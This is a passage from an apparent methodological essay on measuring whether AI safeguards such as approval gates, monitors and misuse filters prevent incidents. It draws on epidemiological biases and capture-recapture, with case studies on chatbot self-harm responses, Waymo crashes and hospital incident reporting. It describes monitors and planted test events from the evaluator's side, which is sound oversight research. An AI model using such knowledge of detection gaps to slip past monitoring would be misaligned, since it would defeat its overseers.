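The monitor prevents a fifth of the incidents and triples the share that the company records, from 20% to 60%, so the number of recorded incidents rises by a factor of 2.4. The company can calculate only that factor from its incident records. A monitor that prevented no incidents and raised detection to 48% would produce the same factor, as would one that prevented half of all incidents and raised detection to 96%.

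Medicine has the same difficulty. Vart cites a study in which people who started taking statins were 46% more likely to be diagnosed with dementia than people who did not. Patients who have heard about possible side effects may be quicker to see a doctor about their memory, so the drug could raise the number of diagnoses without causing any dementia. Hernán and Robins note that the problem disappears when treatment cannot affect whether anybody finds the outcome, as with deaths recorded in an independent registry.

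Like deaths in a death registry, some AI harms would come to light with or without the monitor, such as a large payment to the wrong account that the customer is certain to notice. The analyst can use these harms to estimate the monitor's effect on occurrence, then compare that estimate with the ratio for all recorded incidents to estimate its effect on recording. This assumes that the monitor prevents obvious and less obvious harms equally well, which it may not.

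A company can also run the monitor in both groups but let it block actions and alert staff in only one. In the other group, the monitor works silently, and researchers read its log later. Detection is then similar in both groups, and the comparison shows what blocking and alerting prevent. The company would still need to intervene in the silent group to prevent serious harm, such as an agent emptying a customer's account.

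Whichever design the analyst uses, actions that the monitor blocks and deletions that a reviewer refuses at the approval gate are not incidents. Counting them as incidents would make the safeguard look worse each time it worked.

### Selecting on a database entry

Studying only the deployments in an incident database, as an analyst without a full list of deployments might do, can hide most of the gate's effect because it excludes deployments that had no incidents. Suppose that 1,000 deployments with the gate have 100 recorded incidents in a year, while 1,000 similar deployments without it have 200. The gate has halved the number of incidents. If incidents fall at random, the 100 will involve about 95 deployments and the 200 about 181. Deployments in the database then average 1.05 incidents each with the gate and 1.10 without it, so the gate appears to prevent only 5% of incidents.

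Selection can also make an effect appear where none exists. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* gives a simplified account of British testing early in the pandemic, when health workers could get a test whatever their symptoms but other people had to be ill enough to need hospital care. Among the people tested, health workers would seem to have milder disease, even if they were at greater risk.

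Companies with the gate may resemble the health workers. Suppose 10 in every 100 incidents are severe, with or without the gate, and all companies publish their severe incidents. Companies with the gate also publish half of their minor incidents, while the others publish a tenth. For every 100 incidents in each group, the database receives 10 severe and 45 minor ones from companies with the gate, and 10 severe and 9 minor ones from the rest. Severe incidents make up 18% of the database's records from companies with the gate and 53% of those from the rest, although the gate has no effect on severity.

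To avoid the first error, the analyst should list the deployments before follow-up starts and keep those with no incidents in the analysis. Avoiding the second error requires equal reporting in both groups or a correction for the difference.

### Counting time before the gate was on

Suppose 100 deployments each run 40,000 tasks a year, with 40 incidents per million tasks. Half of them switch on a gate on 1 July, and the gate has no effect. The adopters have 40 incidents before 1 July and 40 from then on, and the other deployments have 80 over the year.

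An analyst labels the adopters "protected" and counts all 2 million of their tasks in that group, but assigns their 40 incidents from before 1 July to the unprotected group because the gate was off then. This makes the protected rate 20 per million (40 incidents in 2 million tasks) and the unprotected rate 60 per million (120 in 2 million), so the useless gate appears to prevent two-thirds of incidents. The analyst should also move the adopters' tasks from before 1 July to the unprotected group. There are then 40 incidents in 1 million protected tasks and 120 in 3 million unprotected tasks, or 40 per million in each group.

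Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because the counting method makes it impossible for the protected group to have an incident before July. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which researchers deliberately made errors of this kind. They got a hazard ratio (a close relative of the rate ratio) of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. When they aligned the starting dates, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the result of a randomised trial. Hansford and colleagues also cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, which found at least one avoidable bias of this type in over 75% of them.

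Splitting the tasks correctly may not remove all of the bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, give the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Scientists have to live long enough to win. Leaving out the years between the discovery and the prize removes part of the winners' advantage, but the winners all survived those years, while some of the scientists in the comparison group did not.

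Agent projects can have the same problem. If companies cancel a project after its first serious incident, only projects without one last long enough to get a gate, and these were probably safer already. The monthly trials help because they compare a project that adopts the gate in March only with projects that are still running without a gate that month. The analyst still has to adjust for each project's record up to then.

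### Treating different gates as one

Two companies can both say they have an approval gate when their gates cover different actions. Suppose a gate halves the incidents among the actions it covers, and each company would have 40 incidents per million tasks without one. One company's gate covers every irreversible action, so its rate falls to 20. The other's covers only payments, which cause a quarter of its incidents, so its rate falls to 35. If both run the same number of tasks, their combined rate is 27.5 and the rate ratio is 0.69. The ratio is 0.5 for the full gate and about 0.88 for the payments-only gate, so the combined ratio describes neither. It would also change with the mix of companies, even if every gate worked as before.

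Srivastava and Sah propose scoring automation on who makes the decision, how easily people can override the system, and how fast they detect a failure. The highest of the three scores becomes the overall level, so an agent that needs approval for every action still counts as fully automated if nobody can override it. The rule is a sensible warning to designers, but an analyst should keep the scores separate because two systems with the same overall level can fail in different ways.

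The logs should also show which actions the gate covers, what reviewers see before they decide, and whether engineers can bypass the gate. If a company redesigns its gate midyear, the analyst should treat the new version as a separate strategy with its own starting date.

### Ignoring displacement

A safeguard can also move incidents elsewhere. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 misuse incidents a month. The developer of the first adds a filter that stops 60 of them, but the users behind 40 of those switch to the second chatbot and succeed there. The first chatbot now has 40 incidents and the second has 140, a ratio of 0.29, so the filter appears to prevent 71% of misuse. The first developer, looking only at its own records, would see a fall of 60%. Across both chatbots, incidents fell from 200 to 180, or by 10%.

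Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. Hernán and Robins leave out both interference and the effects of extending a treatment to a wider population from their framework, but an analyst studying misuse needs to account for both. The outcome should cover every system that a blocked user could easily switch to, which usually requires data from several developers. If both developers added filters, blocked users would have fewer systems to switch to, so an industry-wide rule might prevent much more than 10%.

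The approval gate can cause displacement inside a company. Employees who are tired of waiting for a reviewer may run an agent without a gate from a personal account. Counting incidents for the whole company, rather than only for the official deployment, would include at least some of the resulting harm.

### When no comparison group is left

If a vendor switches on the gate for every customer on the same day, nobody follows the "no gate" strategy after that, and adjustment cannot replace the missing group. We can still compare with earlier months, but only by making assumptions about what would have happened without the gate. The same problem is less obvious when adoption depends entirely on maturity. If every well-run company has a gate and no badly run one does, the data contain both groups but no two companies that are alike except for the gate.

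Sometimes the analyst can estimate the effect of removing a gate instead of introducing one. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) considers a population in which most people already take aspirin. Few of them can start, but researchers can compare those who stop with those who continue. Similarly, if some companies later remove the gate, an analyst can compare them with similar companies that keep it. The result may differ from the effect of introducing a gate, because staff who have worked with one may have learned to give their agents safer instructions. Companies that remove the gate may also differ from those that keep it, for example by being unusually confident in their agents or short of money for reviewers.

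Where data exist on both starting and stopping, Hernán and Robins suggest using one comparison to check the other. If incidents appear to fall when companies adopt the gate and also when they remove it, at least one comparison is probably unfair.

If every company adopts the gate at the same time and none removes it, the records contain no concurrent comparison. Unless the analyst can defend a comparison with earlier months, the correct conclusion is that the effect is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend "principled abstention", which they regard as a valid finding, when the evidence is too weak to estimate a trend.

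## Measuring exposure and choosing an outcome

The rate ratio in the target trial compares incidents per unit of use, so the analyst has to decide how to measure use and which events to count. Miles are the obvious measure for self-driving cars, but few other AI systems have an equivalent. For AI in hospitals, Santoro lists three candidates: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient visits during which an AI system is running. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees, so the same number of injuries gives a much lower rate per output than per visit.

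### Matching the denominator to the risk

The denominator should be the number of occasions on which the harm could happen and the safeguard could act. For the approval gate, those occasions are irreversible actions. Agent tasks are a coarser measure, because many tasks involve no irreversible action.

Suppose a company's agents run 1 million tasks a year, of which 100,000 include an irreversible action and 40 end in an incident. The company introduces a gate at the start of the next year, and during that year employees also begin using the agents to summarise documents. The total rises to 3 million tasks, but the number with an irreversible action and the number of incidents stay the same. The rate falls from 40 incidents per million tasks to 13, so the gate appears to have prevented two-thirds of incidents. However, the rate is still 40 incidents per 100,000 tasks with an irreversible action.

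Counts of users or companies are even coarser measures of exposure. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but Santoro points out that nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

A finer denominator can also mislead, because the safeguard may change it. Suppose engineers tired of waiting at an approval gate tell their agents to archive files instead of deleting them. Over the same number of tasks, irreversible actions fall from 100,000 to 60,000 and incidents from 40 to 24. The rate per irreversible action does not change, so the gate appears useless, although it prevented 16 incidents. The rate per task falls by 40%. If the mix of tasks is similar with and without the gate, incidents per task is the better measure of the gate's total effect, and incidents per irreversible action measures how much safer the remaining actions are.

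The rates for the two groups also have to be in the same units. The robotaxi company Waymo gives an example from American road statistics for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own crashed vehicles and miles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. A fleet as safe as the average driver would look almost twice as dangerous if it were compared with the 1.9. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents if one company logs each agent that fails during a shared job and another logs one failure for the whole job.

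### The chatbot self-harm study

Nobody publishes a full count of risky chatbot conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate one for their case study on self-harm. The subject in their template is conversations between US users and chatbots, and an opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count an event when a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The period is a calendar year, and they compare 2025 with 2024.

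They built the estimate in four steps:

1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months with straight lines.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic (about 75%, falling to 60%) and the American share of its users (18%) to estimate the weekly US users of all chatbots. The result rose from 34 million to 243 million.
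3. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied these by the share of bad responses, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

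Harmful responses rose by a factor of 1.67 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so harmful responses per relevant conversation fell by about 44% (1.67/3 ≈ 0.56). The paper prints the fraction upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3/1.7 is 1.76. The error does not affect its conclusion that the rate fell.

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues then assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values accordingly and classified each draw. "Mitigating", meaning that use grew while harm per use fell, received 58.6% of the weight. "Escalating" received 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

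### Whether safeguards caused the fall

The user numbers matter much less to this result than they seem to. The harm estimate for 2024 is simply 60% of that year's conversations, so the result depends on how far the average share of bad responses dropped below 60% in 2025. If use grew steadily through the year, about 44% of the relevant conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 36% from October:

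0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

Dividing 33% by 60% gives the same 0.56, so the whole fall comes from the shares of bad responses, which Mengesha and colleagues derived from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The random draws treat harm and exposure as separate measurements, even though an error in the user numbers would affect both and largely cancel in the ratio. An error in the grades would remain, so the 58.6% is a poor guide to how certain the fall is.

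In OpenAI's automated tests, its October 2025 model scored 91% compliant in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The percentage fall could still be about right if failures in ordinary conversations fell by the same proportion.

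But the size of the decline depends on the test. On the test above, failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same models' failures fell by 47% and 44% on two other self-harm tests. Clinicians found 52% fewer bad answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, the older model that people used in 2024. If GPT-4o responded badly 60% of the time, a 52% reduction would put the October model at 29%, rather than at 8%, which would be an 87% reduction. Harm per conversation would then have fallen by 29% if the improvement came in August, or by only 19% if it came in October.

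The study also assumes that every other chatbot improved as ChatGPT did. Google had released no comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues note that companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. If other chatbots had a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and did not improve, the fall would be about 30%.

Incident databases offer a separate but weak check. Individual cases rose from two to six in the AIID, and from one to three in the OECD monitor after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general commentary. Conversations also rose threefold, so neither series shows a fall in harm per conversation. These counts are tiny, and journalists may have covered such cases more readily in 2025.

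Even if responses did improve as much as the study estimates, it would be unclear which change caused the improvement. OpenAI replaced its default model in August 2025 and updated the new one in October. Between the two, it began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that the company was adjusting its thresholds for blocking content and strengthening its protections in long conversations. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI estimates that bad responses about self-harm fell by 65% as it introduced the October model and "additional safeguards", but gives no separate figure for either.

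### An index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, attempts a similar calculation for generative AI as a whole. Its incident index averages four series: AIID entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child-abuse material. Its usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each series is set to 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data.

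By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Their ratio was 0.20, down 80% in two years. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series, so the direction does not depend on any single source. But these checks cannot detect a bias that affects several series at once.

According to the report, press attention raises the AIID count, but journalists also lose interest in failures as they become routine, and this growing underreporting probably matters far more. If the probability of recording an incident had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the whole decline would disappear. That is a large drop, but the AIID's growth may depend on how much time its editors have, which did not increase 19-fold. The number of lawsuits also depends on how quickly lawyers take up a new kind of claim.

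The company figures have a different problem, because they include misuse that safeguards stopped. When a developer gets better at finding and banning abusive accounts, the incident index rises. The report argues that the true decline is therefore larger than the measured one. Because each series measures change from its own starting point, this is true only if the companies caught a growing share of misuse.

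On the usage side, reasoning models process far more text for the same question, and Google's total includes AI that runs inside ordinary searches. AIID incidents per dollar spent on model access fell by 91% in two years, as spending grew 25-fold. The ratio of OpenAI's enforcement figures to ChatGPT messages, the only comparison within one company, fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The choice of denominator and the mix of sources can therefore make a modest improvement look dramatic. The index is even weaker for agents inside companies, where the approval gate operates, because most of its usage series measure consumers. Without good usage data, an analyst may do better to compare against other incidents from the same source instead of dividing by usage.

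### Outcomes that are hard to miss

A reliable denominator does not help much if the two groups record incidents differently. America's federal road-safety regulator estimates that drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Until June 2025, operators of self-driving cars had to report any contact that caused damage. If they reported everything, a robotaxi as safe as a human driver would appear to have 2.5 times as many damage-only crashes (1/0.4) and about 1.5 times as many injury crashes (1/0.68). Crashes that set off an airbag or kill somebody are much harder to miss or hide, so both groups' records of them should be closer to complete.

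These outcomes are also less sensitive to changes in reporting rules. Waymo (2025) explains that from 16 June 2025, operators no longer had to report every crash without injuries. They must now report those causing up to $1,000 of damage only if a single vehicle is involved or the automated car strikes something. An operator must therefore report a gentle bump by its robotaxi, but may not have to report one by another driver. No human crash data follow this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its damage-only crashes with those of human drivers. Operators had to report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments both before and after the change.

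Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for the new reporting rule in their driverless-car example. They divide 537 crashes in 2024 by an estimated 57 million miles, and 1,021 crashes in 2025 by 187 million. The rate falls from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "Mitigating" receives 91% of the weight. But the narrower rule applied for just over half of 2025, so the rate may have fallen partly because companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

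Severe outcomes are rare, so the analyst has few to compare. In the invented example, the companies with the approval gate had 80 true incidents and those without it had 100. If one incident in 20 takes down a website or causes a loss large enough to appear in the audited accounts, that leaves four severe incidents to compare with five. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. A gate may also prevent severe incidents better than minor ones, for example because reviewers look harder at large payments, so its effect on severe incidents may not apply to the rest.

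When setting a severity threshold, the analyst should count every incident above it. Waymo counts crashes with "serious injury or worse" because leaving out deaths would make a car look safer if it turned serious injuries into fatal ones.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes its crashes and its mileage, which makes it the best-measured AI system in public use. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

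| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Data on Waymo's crashes come from the federal reports, and the human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, matched the two by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark excludes freeways.

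Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for underreporting, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities, but the finding of a reduction does not depend on it. Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in airbag crashes, for which it makes no correction.

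Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, handled reporting differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first removed duplicates from the federal data, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then read the accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Only 22% of the 736 crashes that met their criteria passed this test. Of those that passed, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which travelled about 50 million miles in the study period (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The test relies on judgement, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every account will become impractical as fleets grow. But their finding supports Waymo's result without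 using Waymo's correction.

The two analyses disagree about individual cities. Waymo finds that injury crashes fell most in San Francisco, by 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions in police-reportable crashes as 35% in San Francisco, 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. California's police data miss many damage-only crashes, which would make human drivers look safer there, but this could fully explain the disagreement only if the problem were much worse in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. The periods also differ, as the IIHS data end in 2024. The evidence for a large overall reduction is strong, but the figure for any one city depends heavily on which outcome is measured.

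Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than human drivers, who can be drowsy, impaired or inattentive. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different alternatives. The average is the right comparison if a robotaxi replaces a typical driver, but the benefit may be smaller if it replaces a professional taxi driver. Waymo knows of no public data that would show whether it is.

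Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Waymo has no data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

For studying safeguards, the main limitation of Waymo's comparison with human drivers is that it estimates the combined effect of sensors, software, limits on where the cars operate, and remote staff who advise a car when its software is uncertain. All of Waymo's driverless miles had remote assistance available, so the comparison cannot measure how many crashes that safeguard prevents. Estimating its effect would require miles with and without it, or a major change to it on a known date. Waymo's main results also combine every version of its software, because dividing the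 miles between versions would make each estimate less precise. They therefore cannot be used to tell whether a particular update made the cars safer.

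## Correcting for incidents that go undetected or unreported

Surveillance bias is the error of finding more incidents in one group because people watch it more closely. For example, blood clots after surgery often cause no symptoms, so the number a hospital finds depends partly on how many patients it scans. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, a trial protocol, cites a study in which injured patients had weekly ultrasounds and doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans found.

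Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, looked for this bias in American hospitals, whose payments would soon depend partly on their clot rates. They used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals, which they divided into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. The risk-adjusted clot rate was 5.0 per 1,000 patients in the group that scanned least (32 scans per 1,000) and 13.5 in the group that scanned most (167 scans per 1,000). Hospitals that scored highest on size, accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the lowest scorers (95.5% against 93.3%), yet had more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Patients who chose hospitals with low clot rates would therefore have tended to avoid those that gave preventive treatment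 more often.

The cause could also run the other way, because doctors scan patients who have symptoms, so a hospital with more clots will do more scans. Large hospitals may also have patients who are sicker in ways that insurance claims do not show. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis with detailed clinical records from 208 hospitals. Clot rates still rose with scanning, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with them. The rate was 1.13% of patients in the group of hospitals that scanned least and 1.92% in the group that scanned most. That is a ratio of 1.7, compared with 2.7 in the claims data, so poor risk adjustment may explain part of the earlier result but probably not all of it.

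Extra scans should mostly find small clots, since large ones tend to cause symptoms. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* found this pattern across 16 studies of lung clots. The share of patients scanned accounted for 69% of the variation in how many clots of any size the studies reported, but did not correlate significantly with the number of larger ones. Sixteen studies are too few to rule out a weaker link.

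### Whether frequent reporting is a good or a bad sign

Detected incidents are counted only if staff report them. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003, collects reports of patient safety incidents from health service staff. Acute hospitals sent it 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Reports rose because far more hospitals had joined the system and got used to reporting, not because hospitals had become many times more dangerous.

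Differences between hospitals are harder to interpret. Regulators have treated a hospital's reporting rate as a clue to how safe it is, but NPSA (2009), the agency that ran the system, told hospitals that high, consistent reporting tended to go with a stronger safety culture. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) supported the agency's view in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, finding that hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results in staff surveys on safety culture and better risk-management ratings. Death rates at these hospitals, adjusted for patient mix, were neither higher nor lower.

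Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, returned to the question when reporting was much more common, and again found no link between reporting and death rates. Reporting was higher where staff said that their hospital encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Reporting was not significantly correlated with the share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month (0.09), but it was with the share who had reported one (0.18). All of these correlations are weak, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The abstract also links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but the paper's tables show no significant association between claims and total reporting.

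A high reporting rate is therefore not proof of safety either. Death rates are a crude measure of safety, as Howell and colleagues accept, so both studies could have missed a real relationship between safety and reporting. Howell's team advises no longer using reporting rates to judge hospitals. Reporting rates would be just as ambiguous in the system that Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They warn that even a legal duty to report may produce only superficial compliance if reporting is not in companies' interests.

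### What a count can reveal

More years of the same reports would not settle the matter, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that the number of incidents in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, with mean L. Each incident enters the record with probability p, independently of the others. To find the probability of k recorded incidents, we add up every true total n that could have produced them:

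P(k) = Σ [e^(−L) Lⁿ / n!] × [n! / (k! (n−k)!)] p^k (1−p)^(n−k), for all n ≥ k

The first bracket is the probability that n incidents happen, and the rest is the probability that exactly k of them enter the record. Cancelling n! and taking everything that does not depend on n outside the sum leaves:

P(k) = [e^(−L) (Lp)^k / k!] × Σ [L(1−p)]^(n−k) / (n−k)!

The remaining sum equals e^(L(1−p)), so:

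P(k) = e^(−Lp) (Lp)^k / k!

The recorded count also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean L × p. Because L and p appear only as a product, a company with an average of 80 incidents and a 40% recording probability has the same distribution of recorded counts as one with an average of 320 incidents and a 10% probability, or one that records all of its incidents and averages 32. Ten more years of data would give a more precise estimate of the mean of 32, but wouldn't help distinguish between these companies.

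A comparison between groups also depends on the share of incidents each group records. In the approval-gate example, adopters recorded 1.6 times as many incidents per task as non-adopters. If adopters record four times as large a share of their incidents as non-adopters do, their true rate would be 0.4 times the non-adopters' rate. If they record 0.8 times as large a share, their true rate would be twice the non-adopters' rate.

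If the true number of incidents were the same every month, an analyst could estimate p, the probability that an incident is recorded, from the counts alone. The recorded counts would vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the analyst could calculate p from the size of the difference. But real incidents tend to come in clusters, which makes counts vary more, so this method is of little practical use and the analyst needs information from outside the counts.

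### Matching two lists

One source of such information is a second, separate list of incidents. Comparing the two lists is a form of capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

For the approval gate, the first list could be the companies' own incident logs and the second could be complaints from customers. If the logs contain n₁ incidents, the complaints contain n₂, and m incidents are in both, the simple estimate of the true total is:

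N = n₁ × n₂ / m

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in companies' logs (n₁) | 32 | 10 |
| Incidents in customers' complaints (n₂) | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents in both (m) | 8 | 2 |
| Simple estimate | 80 | 100 |
| Chapman's estimate | 76 | 76 |

Eight of the 20 incidents that adopters' customers complained about are also in the logs, which suggests that the logs contain 40% of all adopters' incidents. For non-adopters, the overlap is two of 20, which suggests 10%. The simple estimates are therefore 80 incidents in 4 million tasks for adopters and 100 in 2 million for non-adopters, or 20 and 50 incidents per million tasks, a rate ratio of 0.4.

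The simple formula has no answer if no incident is in both lists, which would happen to the non-adopters about one time in ten with lists of this size. It also tends to give too high a figure when there are few matches. Chapman's formula reduces both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For adopters this is 33 × 21 / 9 − 1 = 76, and for non-adopters 11 × 21 / 3 − 1 = 76. The rates become 19 and 38 per million, and the rate ratio rises to 0.5.

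That matches the gate's true effect only by coincidence, because neither formula adjusts for the adopters' better security. Both estimate the ratio of the true incident rates, which is 0.4 in the example. Chapman's figure for the non-adopters is well below the true 100 because their lists are short. Over many repetitions it would average about 93, with many estimates too low and a few far too high.

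The larger problem is that the result depends on only two matches, so a single matching error can change it greatly. With one match, the simple rate ratio would be 0.2, and with three it would be 0.6. If the analyst fails to see that a dropped table in the logs and a customer's complaint about missing orders are the same event, the estimate for non-adopters doubles to 200.

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) compared staff reports with a review of patients' case notes for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. The case notes revealed 303 incidents and the staff reports 54, with 33 in both, so the two sources together contained 324. The simple formula estimates the total at 303 × 54 / 33 ≈ 496, which would mean that about a third of incidents were in neither source and that staff had reported only 11%.

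### When the lists depend on each other

Capture-recapture assumes that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. Severity often breaks this assumption, because both staff and customers notice a large loss. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 200 of them severe, and each list contains half of the severe ones and a tenth of the minor ones. Each list then has 180 incidents and 58 are in both, so the formula gives a total of about 560. In this example, applying the formula separately to severe and minor incidents gives the correct totals of 200 (100 × 100 / 50) and 800 (80 × 80 / 8).

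Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. The reviewers in the study by Sari and colleagues found all 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed a patient, but staff had reported incidents in only six of them. The case note review was best at finding harmful incidents, which staff were especially unlikely to report, so the estimate of 496 is probably somewhat too high.

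An approval gate could make the two lists depend on each other among adopters only. Suppose that when a customer complains, support staff look up who approved the action and add the incident to the company's log. If this raised the number of matches from 8 to 12 without changing the length of either list, the estimate for adopters would fall from 80 to 53 and the rate ratio from 0.4 to 0.27. The gate would appear more effective because staff were adding incidents from complaints to the log.

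With only two lists, an analyst cannot tell whether an incident's presence on one affects its chance of appearing on the other. With a third, such as insurance claims, the analyst can estimate the dependence between each pair, but must still assume there is no further dependence among all three. Adding more lists does not help with incidents that nobody could have noticed, such as a slow data leak that leaves no trace.

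### Planting test events

A company can measure detection by creating harmless imitations of incidents and checking how many reach its log. For example, an agent might delete a table of invented customers or send a payment to an account that the company controls. If 20 of 50 planted events reach the log, its sensitivity (the share of incidents it captures) is 40%. Dividing the adopters' 32 recorded incidents by 0.4 gives an estimated 80 incidents in total.

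With only 50 planted events, the adopters' true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so their total could be between about 60 and 116 incidents. The non-adopters' total is even less certain. If 5 of their 50 planted events reach the log, their sensitivity could be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and their 10 recorded incidents could imply a total between about 47 and 230. The organisations that are worst at detection therefore need the most test events.

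The planted events must also resemble real incidents. Suppose that 25 of the 50 are obvious and 25 are subtle, and that the company finds 18 of the obvious ones and 2 of the subtle ones. It has found 40% of the planted events, but if four in five real incidents are subtle, it finds only about 21% of real incidents, and its 32 recorded incidents imply a true total of about 154. The analyst should report sensitivity separately for each kind of incident. Staff who know that a test is under way may look harder than usual, so only the people who run it should know when it happens.

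If an agent requests a planted table deletion and the reviewer at an approval gate refuses it, the test has measured prevention, not detection. To measure detection, the company has to plant events that have already passed the gate, by starting the test with the table missing and seeing whether anyone notices. It should run the same tests on teams with and without the gate, because a sensitivity figure from one group may be wrong for the other.

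### Auditing a sample of the logs

Auditors can look for real incidents instead of planted ones. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, and Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes the audit's design. Investigators examined the care of 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. They asked the hospitals about 266 of these. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. In many cases staff did not think the event counted as harm, often because their hospital defined harm narrowly.

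HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* also measured reporting separately, using 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and they reported five. Fifteen events are too few to estimate the reporting rate precisely, but these hospitals clearly had trouble with both detection and reporting. Better detection alone would therefore leave many harm events out of official data.

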